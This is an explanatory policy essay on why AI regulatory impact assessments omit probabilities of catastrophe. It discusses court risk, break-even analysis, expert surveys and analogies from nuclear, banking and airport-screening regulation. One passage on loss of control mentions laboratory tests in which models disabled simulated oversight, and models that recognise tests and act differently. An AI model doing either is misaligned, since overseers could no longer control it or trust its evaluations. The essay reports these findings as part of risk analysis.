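Officials gave no probability of mass death or extinction in the AI assessments and did not explain why. They gave reasons only for not quantifying broader benefits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it lacked data on the value of preventing cyberattacks, and the European Commission classed improvements in safety as impossible to calculate. In the UK, DSIT gave priority to effects that were more certain. Scholars and commentators suspect other motives, including fear of losing in court. Some of these reasons fit the documents much better than others, and several would apply to any disaster that has never happened.

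### Missing numbers are common

Like AI rules, many other rules lack figures for their benefits. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two, and for 47 they did not quantify the benefits at all. OMB told Congress that 36.7% of 30 major rules it reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. That count excludes rules that only move federal money from one group to another.

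For 77 of the 106 rules, the agency blamed missing data, modelling difficulties or something similar. It called an effect unquantifiable in principle for only nine rules, usually citing values such as dignity or fairness. Masur and Posner found that those nine rules also had ordinary benefits the agency could have counted. The European Commission similarly put safety and fundamental rights in one row of a table and called the whole row impossible to calculate.

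Agencies could sometimes have collected the data they lacked. In a rule on gluten-free labels, US health officials wrote that nobody had studied how much labelled food people with coeliac disease eat, although the officials had run similar surveys. Such surveys cannot measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, but officials could have asked experts to estimate it, as DSIT did for consumers' trust in AI.

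An agency's experience also matters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the energy and transport departments, which have built up models and data over many years, produced 35 of the 50 rules that had at least some figures for both costs and benefits. The Commerce Department, which proposed the 2024 AI rules, issued none of the 106 rules. Robinson lists other possible causes, including too little time, too little training, weak enforcement by OMB and worry about undermining the administration's preferred policy, but considers it unclear how much each contributes.

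### No accepted probability

Officials have no undisputed probability of AI catastrophe to cite. In a paper with five scenarios for AI in 2030, the UK government wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. Both statements would be true whether the probability were one in a thousand or one in a billion.

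Economists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and of uncertainty when they know only the outcomes. Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, writes in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis is difficult or perhaps impossible under uncertainty.

Disagreement inside a government can also keep a number out of an assessment. Sunstein (2014) points out in *The Limits of Quantification* that individual officials may believe they know a probability while the government as a whole cannot agree on one. A minister who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and a minister who thinks the idea is science fiction can both approve a sentence about "severe risks", even though neither would approve the other's number.

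US officials put a number on the harm from climate change despite such disagreement. In 2010 they estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $23, within a range of $6 to $66, and in 2013 they raised the central figure to about $36. Sunstein notes that nobody regards these numbers as final.

The UK assessment also shows that officials sometimes publish a figure despite weak evidence. DSIT estimated that clearer regulation could increase yearly spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion by 2025. Its central and optimistic forecasts of that spending were £20 billion apart, and it assumed that clearer regulation would deliver 10% to 20% of the difference. In its study for the department, Frontier Economics estimated that a central AI regulator could reduce UK AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 by £3 billion more than changes to existing regulation would, but nobody could check either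 organisation's figure against experience.

Lack of data is therefore only part of the explanation, because the size of the possible error also matters. The £20 billion difference limits how wrong the first estimate can be, just as a known total limited the error in DSIT's estimate of workplace discrimination. By contrast, two good-faith estimates of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

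Like any unprecedented risk, AI catastrophe has no track record, and AI also changes so quickly that an estimate could be out of date before the rule took effect.

### No evidence that the rule would work

Even with an accepted probability, officials would need to know how much a rule lowers it. Not knowing this can be enough to keep them from producing a number, as happened with a US rule on deepwater drilling. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department required new safety measures on wells. Officials counted 4,123 deepwater wells and one catastrophic spill, so they put the chance of such a spill at 1 in 4,123 for each new well. Masur and Posner consider this calculation crude, partly because it ignores how many years each well had operated.

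Officials then declined to estimate how much the new measures would reduce that chance, writing that they lacked the data to adapt a Canadian study of similar measures. They could instead have shown the benefit for several possible reductions. The spill had cost BP $42.2 billion by February 2013. At a chance of 1 in 4,123 per well, the expected loss is about $10 million per well, so measures that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1 million per well, and measures that removed half about $5 million.

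The AI documents lack more information, because officials had neither the baseline probability nor the reduction. The reduction is also harder to estimate for these rules than for a valve or a blowout preventer, which acts on the accident directly. The two US proposals would have given officials information about customers and training runs, and the UK's preferred option relied on existing regulators to persuade businesses to act. To estimate the effect of such a rule, an analyst has to predict what officials would learn, what they would do about it and whether developers abroad would continue anyway. The first two problems would arise with a reporting rule for any other rare disaster, but the third is especially serious for AI because a model trained in one country can do harm in all of them.

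### Fear of losing in court

US courts can strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency did not reason properly from the evidence. Masur and Posner suspect that this encourages agencies to call benefits unquantifiable. An agency that publishes a low estimate may have to admit that its rule fails a cost-benefit test, which is embarrassing and gives opponents an argument in court. If it publishes a high estimate based on little data, companies can respond with their own estimates.

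Bressler (2023), in *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis*, raised a similar worry about catastrophes while encouraging readers to comment on OMB's draft of Circular A-4. Bressler thought that estimates of their probability, at least for human-caused catastrophes, "may be viewed as too speculative" and might not get through public comment and OIRA's review. This is one commentator's impression of how reviewers would react, and Bressler did not describe a case of OIRA rejecting such a number. It is still useful testimony because Bressler supported the draft and wanted agencies to take catastrophes seriously.

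Court rulings give agencies at least as much reason to fear leaving numbers out. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against limits on mercury from power plants that would cost $9.6 billion a year. The EPA had valued the benefits of less mercury at only about $5 million, because it put a dollar figure on just one of them, avoiding harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It described others, such as healthier hearts, in words. The agency expected total benefits of at least $37 billion a year, nearly all because the same equipment would also reduce soot and other fine particles.

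The ruling rested on the EPA's failure to consider cost before deciding to regulate. But Masur and Posner argue that the EPA lost because of the missing figures, which made the costs look absurd. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not even rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), an appeals court objected more directly to a missing number, finding that the agency had acted arbitrarily by giving no dollar value to lower greenhouse gas emissions. The challengers were environmentalists who wanted stricter fuel economy standards, so an agency that leaves a benefit unvalued can be sued by people who think its rule is too weak. Masur and Posner call such rulings rare.

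Financial regulation is a closer comparison with AI because it aims partly to prevent a rare and very costly crisis. Sunstein writes that courts seemed to be demanding a lot of quantification from financial regulators, and cites *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on shareholders' nominations of company directors because the regulator had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. Two years later, in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*, the same court upheld a rule that made more investment funds register and report data. It rejected the complaint that the regulator had not quantified how much the data would help prevent future financial crises. An agency that wanted AI developers to report on their models could cite that ruling.

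The executive orders that require cost-benefit analysis give opponents no right to sue, but judges may still read the analysis when deciding whether an agency acted rationally. Sunstein separates whether courts should demand such an analysis from whether regulators should produce one. A regulator might reasonably want judges to be lenient about a speculative estimate and still want ministers or agency heads to see it.

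Fear of litigation can partly explain why US documents are cautious about AI and other risks with little data. DSIT also gave no probability in the UK, where fear of litigation explains very little because courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament over a poor impact assessment.

### Purpose, timing and accounting

The legal purpose of a rule can draw officials' attention away from catastrophe. The Bureau of Industry and Security based its reporting rule on a law about military supplies, and the European Commission based the AI Act mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market. AI has so many uses that governments often regulate it under powers meant for something else, which makes this problem worse for AI than for a hazard with its own law and regulator.

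Officials can still count a wider benefit when a measure has a narrow purpose. Under the EU treaties, the Commission must aim for a high level of protection when a single-market proposal concerns health or safety. US agencies must analyse major rules even when Congress has left them no choice. For example, Masur and Posner recount that when Congress made airline co-pilots obtain a certificate requiring 1,500 hours of flying, the Transportation Department still reported benefits of $23 million and costs of $312.7 million.

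Timing helps explain why the EU said nothing about AI catastrophe in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It doesn't explain the later documents, because the officials who wrote DSIT's assessment and the US reporting proposal knew about the danger and still didn't quantify it. Timing will matter again, however, because an assessment can take a year or more to prepare and AI may change a great deal in that time.

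In the UK, the way officials classify effects gives them little reason to work on the tail. One headline figure in an assessment is the yearly net direct cost to business. For the preferred option, DSIT put this at £29.7 million and the direct benefits to business at zero. It excluded even the extra profit from consumers' trust, because it followed the Regulatory Policy Committee's guidance and treated an effect with several steps between the rule and the result as indirect. The figure leaves out lives saved among the public, because it covers only effects on business. An assessment must also estimate the effect on society as a whole, and that total should include catastrophe. The business measure can explain why officials spent their time on compliance costs, but it gave them no reason to leave catastrophe out of the estimate for society.

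Counting only harm to a country's own residents lowers the estimate, but the effect is similarly limited because the loss of even one country's residents would be enormous. Harm abroad can also reach the country doing the counting. Bressler gives the example of a pandemic that begins in a country with poor biosecurity rules. Americans would die of the disease and suffer from the damage to world trade and stability. The question of whether to count harm abroad also arises with pandemics and climate change.

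### One number that decides everything

Officials may also fear that a figure for extinction would overwhelm the rest of the analysis. None of them gives this reason in the AI documents, but the size of the figure could explain such a fear. At an illustrative £2 million per statistical life, the loss of the UK's entire population of about 68 million comes to £136 trillion. The table applies that figure to the two stricter options in DSIT's assessment, whose net costs over ten years were £351 million and £7,510 million.

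| Assumed cut in the chance of extinction over ten years | Benefit | Option 2 (duty on regulators) | Option 3 (new AI regulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £136 million | Costs exceed benefits | Costs exceed benefits |
| 1 in 100,000 | £1,360 million | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
| 1 in 10,000 | £13,600 million | Benefits exceed costs | Benefits exceed costs |

Nobody can tell from experience which row is right, yet the choice of row determines the result, and the estimates of wages, compliance hours and profit margins would hardly change it. Opponents could use the same method to argue that a new regulator would drive developers to a country with weaker rules and so raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. That guess would outweigh every other benefit in the assessment.

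This worry applies to any risk of extinction. It is a good reason not to let a single guess determine a minister's decision, but leaving the number out also affects the total. In the UK assessment, the omission helped make doing nothing the highest-ranked option.

### Should agencies guess?

Sunstein, Masur and Posner agree that agencies should quantify more than they do, but Sunstein disagrees with the other two about what an agency should do when it has too little evidence to quantify.

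Sunstein argues that regulators should quantify the benefits they can and admit which ones they can't, because some estimates would be speculative, "perhaps preposterously so". They should then use break-even analysis to judge whether an unquantified benefit is large enough to justify the rule. Sometimes they can do this from a minimum or maximum value, or by comparison with something that already has a monetary value, such as a statistical life. If they have no such bound or comparison, they can offer what Sunstein calls a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

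A conditional justification may not settle whether a rule is worth its cost. Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $500 million and reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. If the agency goes ahead and says that the benefits justify the costs, it is being cautious, following a hunch or simply stating its conclusion. Critics might say that it could just as well toss a coin. Sunstein concedes that this objection has considerable force, but replies that the agency has at least identified what it doesn't know and published its assumptions, so that others can challenge them and officials can revisit them when they learn more.

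Masur and Posner argue that the agency should publish its best guess at the benefits as a number, with a statement of how confident it is. They reason that an agency that issues a rule because its benefits justify its costs must already have some idea of how large the benefits are. They call calculating a break-even point "idle" because, in their view, the agency has to estimate every relevant cost and benefit anyway. They also find OMB's advice on break-even analysis puzzling, since it does not tell the agency how to use the result.

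Masur and Posner give the example of a workplace safety inspector who suspects that a new chemical causes cancer. Nobody has studied its effect on people, and masks for the workers would cost $1 million. An economist who accepts only published evidence would put the benefit of the masks at zero. The inspector, drawing on decades of experience, guesses that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying from it, and that half will get ten headaches each, which they would pay $20 per headache to avoid. At $6 million per statistical life, the masks are worth $6,010,000. The inspector may be wrong, but Masur and Posner consider zero more arbitrary than the guess because it leaves out everything the inspector knows.

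To the objection that officials could invent whatever numbers suit them, Masur and Posner reply that a biased agency can slant the rest of its analysis too, and that a published guess is easier to check than a vague claim. They would make agencies plan how to test their guesses and revise them after a set period, such as one or five years. OIRA would track the results and give less weight to agencies that often had to change their estimates.

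Parts of this argument are weaker for an AI catastrophe. The inspector has seen many chemicals turn out to be harmful or harmless, but no official has seen an AI catastrophe, so a guess about one draws on much less experience. Officials would also have trouble revising their guess, because the event may happen only once or never. They could still test some of the smaller guesses that go into the estimate, such as how often developers' safety tests miss a dangerous ability.

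Masur and Posner's answer to another objection fails for extinction. The objection is that tiny risks on both sides of a decision cancel out, so an agency can ignore them. They reply that ignoring the risks will not change the result if both probabilities are very low, although the agency should still state them. That is true of their example, in which drones might help people spy on their neighbours but might also help someone spot a heart attack. For extinction, however, the table shows that a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be worth more than a rule's entire cost, so an analyst would have to compare the small chance that the rule prevents extinction with the chance that it makes extinction more likely.

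Masur and Posner's point about hidden estimates still holds. If officials recommend an AI rule only because it might prevent a catastrophe, and the rule breaks even at a risk reduction of 1 in 5,700, they are acting as if the true reduction were at least that large. Sunstein comes close to accepting this when discussing a US rule against rape in prisons. The Justice Department calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented 1,671 of about 260,000 cases a year, and Sunstein thought the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. His approach requires an agency to give a defensible minimum, while Masur and Posner want its best estimate. The difference matters a great deal for AI because the lowest defensible estimate of a rule's effect may be zero.

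Better estimates also take time and money. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, warns that extra analysis uses staff and budget that an agency could spend on other rules, and that delay does harm when a rule would do a lot of good. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts attention and resources from quantifying benefits. The US reporting rule would have taken developers only about 5,000 hours a year, so a long study of its benefits could have cost more than the rule. A survey of a few dozen experts would have been much cheaper, and it would have given officials a range of estimates to publish alongside the 5,000 hours.

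## Deciding whether to state a probability

Officials who survey experts about AI catastrophe must first decide exactly what to ask, because a figure such as "10%" can mean different things. An analyst can use a probability only if it is stated with the event and period it covers, the policies the forecaster assumed and its source. Public statements about AI often leave out at least one of these.

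### What "10%" can mean

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. At an illustrative $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial example. An analyst who has only the 10% figure doesn't know which loss to multiply it by.

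The analyst can't add up the probabilities for the 18 areas either. If each area had a 10% chance of catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If a single disaster accounted for all 18, the chance would be 10%.

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports an estimate for a much larger event. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could pose a species-ending risk" within ten years. Read literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to end the species, which could be much higher than the chance that it does. An official would have to ask Hubinger which he meant.

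To compare estimates for different periods, an analyst can convert them to yearly probabilities:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − probability over the whole period)^(1 ÷ number of years)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years means a 90% chance of avoiding one for all ten. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but division is inaccurate for large probabilities. An 80% chance over a century is about 1.6% a year, twice the 0.8% that division gives.

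| What the 10% refers to | Yearly probability | Expected loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, within 5 years | 2.09% | 20,900 deaths |
| A million deaths, within 10 years | 1.05% | 10,500 deaths |
| A million deaths, within 100 years | 0.105% | 1,050 deaths |
| Human extinction, within 10 years | 1.05% | 86 million deaths |
| $100 billion of damage, within 10 years | 1.05% | $1.05 billion |

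The formula assumes that the annual risk is constant. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe arrive only after year five, the same 10% over ten years means no risk for the first five years and then about 2.1% a year. A forecaster who gives only the ten-year total leaves the analyst to guess how the risk is spread across the years.

The policies a forecaster assumes should match the assessment's baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, assuming no new safeguards, but safeguards already on the way would lower that chance to 6%. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk would then prevent 6,000 expected deaths over the period, not 10,000. If the forecaster instead expects strict AI laws, the assessment would understate the rule's benefit, because the estimate already includes some of it. The survey's 10% assumed business as usual. With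 "pragmatic" mitigations, the experts still put the chance above 10% for five kinds of harm, including weapons and cyberattacks.

Some estimates also depend on a condition, such as the arrival of AGI. If AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and has a 50% chance of arriving within the period assessed, it adds only five percentage points to the total. The experts consulted for the UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive.

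Finally, the assessment should record whether the probability comes from past events, a model or someone's judgement. If it is a judgement, readers need to know whose. The Government Office for Science noted that many of the experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it. They may still be right, but a survey made up mostly of such experts would need a warning about that interest.

### What official bodies have said

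Several governments have commissioned or published general studies of AI risk that were not meant to justify a rule. These studies also describe the chance of catastrophe mostly in words, so fear of losing in court and the way officials classify costs can't fully explain the missing numbers.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the analysis from a centre run by the research organisation RAND. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six threats.

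| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanic eruption | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Geological record |
| Impact of an asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record, astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, likelihood disputed |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Observations and temperature predictions |
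| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | No figure ("deeply uncertain") | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The RAND team did not report a range of estimates for AI catastrophe, explaining that the likelihood depends on human decisions about the technology's safety and use, and that there is little evidence from which to estimate it. The first reason applies equally to nuclear war, for which the team did report a range. The range is too wide to support a calculation, but it shows readers how far apart the estimates are. The team could have done the same for AI.

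The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an international panel of experts, takes a similar approach. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It reports that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. In 2026, experts still disagree about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them.

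The panel's earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) helps explain the lack of a figure. The experts wrote that little research assesses the risk of losing control of AI, so expert opinion can offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". That standard suits a scientific review, which can wait for better evidence, but officials assessing a regulation must make a recommendation with the evidence they have now.

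The interim report also warns that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. The probability of losing control therefore differs from the probability of mass death, and it excludes disasters in which people deliberately use AI to kill.

In the UK, a Government Office for Science paper described the likelihood of an existential threat from AI only in words, such as a "risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes" (quoted in The Journal, 2023). Readers could easily misjudge such wording. The paper also used "highly unlikely", which means a chance of roughly 10% to 20% on the scale British intelligence analysts use, though many of the experts probably meant far less.

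The Office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It noted that forecasts may miss the effects of laws, public attitudes and combinations of AI systems, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. Surveys of AI experts use different questions and definitions, and some have small or unrepresentative samples. Even so, the Office reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. It could also have given a range for the probability of catastrophe, with the same warnings.

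### The UK's risk register

The UK government does publish probabilities for many other disasters. Its *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, officials place each risk in one of five probability bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is in the 5–25% band, and its impact is rated catastrophic.

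The bands cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic's 5–25% chance over five years is about 1.0–5.6% a year, while the same band over two years gives a terrorist attack a chance of about 2.5–13.4% a year. An impact assessment that uses one of these bands therefore needs to include the period it covers.

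The register gives AI catastrophe no likelihood band because it covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 such risks, states that their systemic and enduring nature makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective, so it describes possible futures instead. Its section on AI discusses risks including bias, fraud, job losses and an arms race, but gives no likelihood and does not discuss loss of control.

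The distinction works for job losses, which could build up over years, but works badly for an AI-assisted attack or a sudden loss of control, which could need an emergency response within hours. When a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI is listed among the chronic risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that DSIT's AI risk register includes such scenarios. DSIT's analysts could therefore start an impact assessment by checking whether their colleagues have already estimated a likelihood.

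An analyst could also start from the national register, which has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They could take the likelihood of a biological attack and estimate how much of it is due to AI. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* mentions that advanced AI might help someone design a biological weapon, and officials must show how AI affects acute risks each time they update the register.

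That would still miss much of the tail. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes. The lowest band also has no lower limit, so it would include both a 1 in 600 chance and a one in a billion chance. For an accident that would kill a million people, "below 0.2%" over five years could mean anywhere from almost no expected deaths to 2,000.

### Reactors and banks

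Nuclear safety analysts had to estimate the chance of severe accidents before many had happened. The Reactor Safety Study (1975), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It used an early form of probabilistic risk assessment, starting from possible first failures such as a burst pipe. It then estimated how often the safety systems would fail after that, using records of broken pumps, valves and other parts, and estimates of operators' mistakes.

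In 1978 a review commissioned by the regulator found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, though it could not determine whether they were too high or too low. The following year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The regulator kept the method and improved it, and its staff now use accident frequencies in cost-benefit analysis. For example, if a core melt would do $100 billion of damage, a modification costing $1 million a year that cut a reactor's annual chance of a melt from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 would have a benefit of $2.5 million a year.

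The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate estimated in 1975. The comparison is rough and not quite fair, because the study covered two American designs and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Even a fivefold error would be small compared with the disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe.

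The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, had data on many more disasters. In its 2010 study of stricter capital rules, it found that a given country had a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, which is a yearly chance of 4–5%. Capital is the money from a bank's owners that absorbs its losses. The Committee averaged the results of several models of how capital affects the chance of a crisis. Some were statistical studies of past crises, and others treated a country's banks as a portfolio of investments that might fail together. On average across the models, raising the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 7% to 8% would lower the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6% to 3.0%.

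The Committee used a median estimate of the loss from a crisis, which was about 60% of a year's national output, added up over the following years. Cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by 1.6 percentage points was therefore worth about 1% of output a year, while the stricter rule would cost about 0.09% of output. If crises did only temporary damage, the loss was nearer 20% of a year's output and the benefit about 0.3%, still more than the cost.

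### Which of these sources AI has

There is no count of past AI catastrophes comparable to the Basel Committee's count of banking crises. Collecting data from more countries would not help much with a global catastrophe, because every country would suffer the same event.

Analysts can sometimes extrapolate from smaller disasters. Willis and colleagues draw partly on smaller eruptions to understand supervolcanoes, which is reasonable because nothing suggests that the largest eruptions work in a fundamentally different way. Small AI incidents may be a fair guide to larger accidents of the same kind, such as a faulty system shutting down one hospital and later a hundred, but they are a poor guide to loss of control because today's incidents come from systems that people could still switch off.

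The method used for reactors is more promising. An analyst could separate loss of control into the chance that a system is capable of escaping human control, the chance that it tends to use that ability, and the chance that people deploy it where it can. Some data exist on these parts, such as laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight. But unlike reactor parts, some AI models recognise tests and respond differently, so a failure rate measured in a laboratory may be too low for a system in use.

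The parts of a system may also fail together, as the reactors at Fukushima did. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same trick defeats them all. Nuclear analysts have spent decades studying such common causes of failure, and AI analysts have far less experience with them.

Today, officials who want a probability of AI catastrophe would have to rely mostly on expert judgement, supported by models of this kind. That is a much weaker basis than the nuclear or banking analysts had.

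### No number, a band, a single figure or a range

Leaving out the probability is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the rule would reduce the risk. It also avoids the danger that ministers will remember a weak figure and forget the warnings beside it. But the benefit then counts as zero in the total, so an analyst who omits the probability should at least explain the omission, as the RAND team did.

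A verbal rating is only a small improvement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control "weakly" plausible. Such a rating can be enough to decide whether the danger deserves sustained study, which is the paper's purpose, but not whether a rule is worth £20 million a year.

Numerical bands are better because officials who would never agree on a figure may agree on a band, and because readers can compare the risk from AI with the risks from floods and pandemics. For AI, an analyst would need to divide the UK register's lowest band further, perhaps at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The analyst would still have to choose a value within a band to calculate an expected loss.

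A single probability fits directly into the expected-loss calculation, and a reviewer can challenge it. But when experts disagree, the analyst has to choose the right kind of average. Suppose officials trust two experts equally, and one puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. The expected loss depends on the ordinary average, about 1 in 2,000. Forecasters often combine such estimates with the geometric mean, which is about 1 in 32,000 here and would make the expected loss 16 times smaller. However, the higher estimate dominates the ordinary average, so readers who saw only that average would learn almost nothing about the second expert's estimate.

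A range includes both experts' estimates, and it can sometimes settle the decision. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people, the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and a statistical life is worth £2 million. The yearly benefit is then between £0.2 million and £200 million, depending on the expert. A rule costing £100,000 a year is worthwhile on either estimate, while one costing £500 million is not, if preventing this disaster is its only benefit. At £20 million, the range shows ministers that their choice depends on which expert they believe.

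A range can also mislead, because its ends depend on whom officials asked and the truth may lie outside them. But a range is usually the best choice if officials can get several independent estimates of the same event. For example, they might write that 30 experts surveyed in 2026 put the yearly chance of AI causing at least a million deaths over the next ten years between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, assuming laws don't change. They should also publish the individual answers, so that readers can see whether one expert or half the group gave estimates near the top of the range.

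## Working out how much risk reduction would justify the cost

Officials who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much a rule would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. US homeland security officials have done this for terrorist attacks, which are also rare and hard to predict.

### The formula

A rule that lowers the probability of a catastrophe has a benefit equal to that reduction multiplied by the loss. It breaks even when this benefit equals its net cost, so

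required reduction in probability = net cost ÷ loss

The net cost is the rule's cost minus the benefits officials have already monetised. Suppose a rule costs £30 million, brings £10 million in other benefits and guards against a disaster that would cause £10 billion of damage. It breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by £20 million ÷ £10 billion, or 0.2 percentage points. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, so ten years of costs should be paired with a ten-year probability.

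This calculation works without a baseline probability, but a baseline helps to show whether a rule could achieve the result. No rule can take 0.2 percentage points off a 0.1% risk. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, therefore divide the cost by the expected loss:

required share of the risk = net cost ÷ (baseline probability × loss)

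If the answer is above 100%, the rule can't break even, because it costs more than all the losses it could prevent.

### Body scanners and border documents

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US airline passengers, began using body scanners in 2008. In 2011 a court ordered it to take public comments on them. TSA's 2013 proposed rule had no break-even analysis. The agency added one to the final rule after commenters criticised its account of costs and benefits.

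TSA's final rule *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) put the cost at $204.57 million a year. Officials considered a suicide bomber destroying one of five types of aircraft and killing everyone on board. They calculated the loss by multiplying the average number of people on board by $9.1 million per statistical life, then adding the cost of a new aircraft and the emergency response. This came to about $1.1 billion for a Boeing 737-700 and $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. The scanners would break even if they prevented one attack on the smaller aircraft every 5.25 years, or one on the larger aircraft every 23.5 years. This is equivalent to lowering the yearly chance of an attack by 19 percentage points for the smaller aircraft or 4 for the larger.

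TSA left out the damage to the wider economy if people became afraid to fly. Counting that damage would have made the target easier to reach, while counting lost privacy, which TSA could not value, would have made it harder. One commenter asked how much the scanners reduced the probability of a successful attack. TSA replied to such requests that its information on effectiveness was classified, so the public knew the target but not whether the scanners would meet it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit later rejected challenges to the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, but those challenges were mainly about privacy.

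Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) had done their own calculation three years earlier in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on TSA's proposal. The proposal stated that scanners generally lower the chance of a successful attack. The critics replied that one more bomb-sniffing dog would lower it too, and that TSA had to show that the reduction justified the cost. They assumed that 1,800 scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year and that a successful attack would cause $25 billion in losses, including economic damage. On these figures, the scanners would break even only if the yearly chance of an otherwise successful attack was 22%, or about one attack every five years. The critics thought this far too high, because nobody had boarded an aircraft in the United States with explosives on their body in the nine years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

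Harper and colleagues' inputs produce the 22% only if it is the chance that a bomber reaches the checkpoint. They assumed that three-quarters of those bombers would fail even without scanners. Dividing their $1.2 billion cost by their $25 billion loss gives a figure that can be compared with TSA's, one destroyed airliner prevented about every 21 years. This is within TSA's range, even though the critics' cost is about six times TSA's and their loss at least five times. The two sides' real disagreement was about how often bombers would succeed without the scanners.

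The risk reduction needed to justify a rule depends as much on the choice of event as on the rule's cost. LaTourrette and Willis studied a proposal to make US citizens show a passport or similar document when they returned by land from Canada or Mexico. The preferred version would cost about $360 million a year. They estimated the baseline risk with an insurance industry model that combines thousands of attack scenarios, with probabilities from regular surveys of experts. The model gave an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value of deaths and injuries, so the rule would have to remove 7% to 13% of the total terrorism risk to justify its cost. If the actual risk were half as large, the rule would have to remove 14% to 26%.

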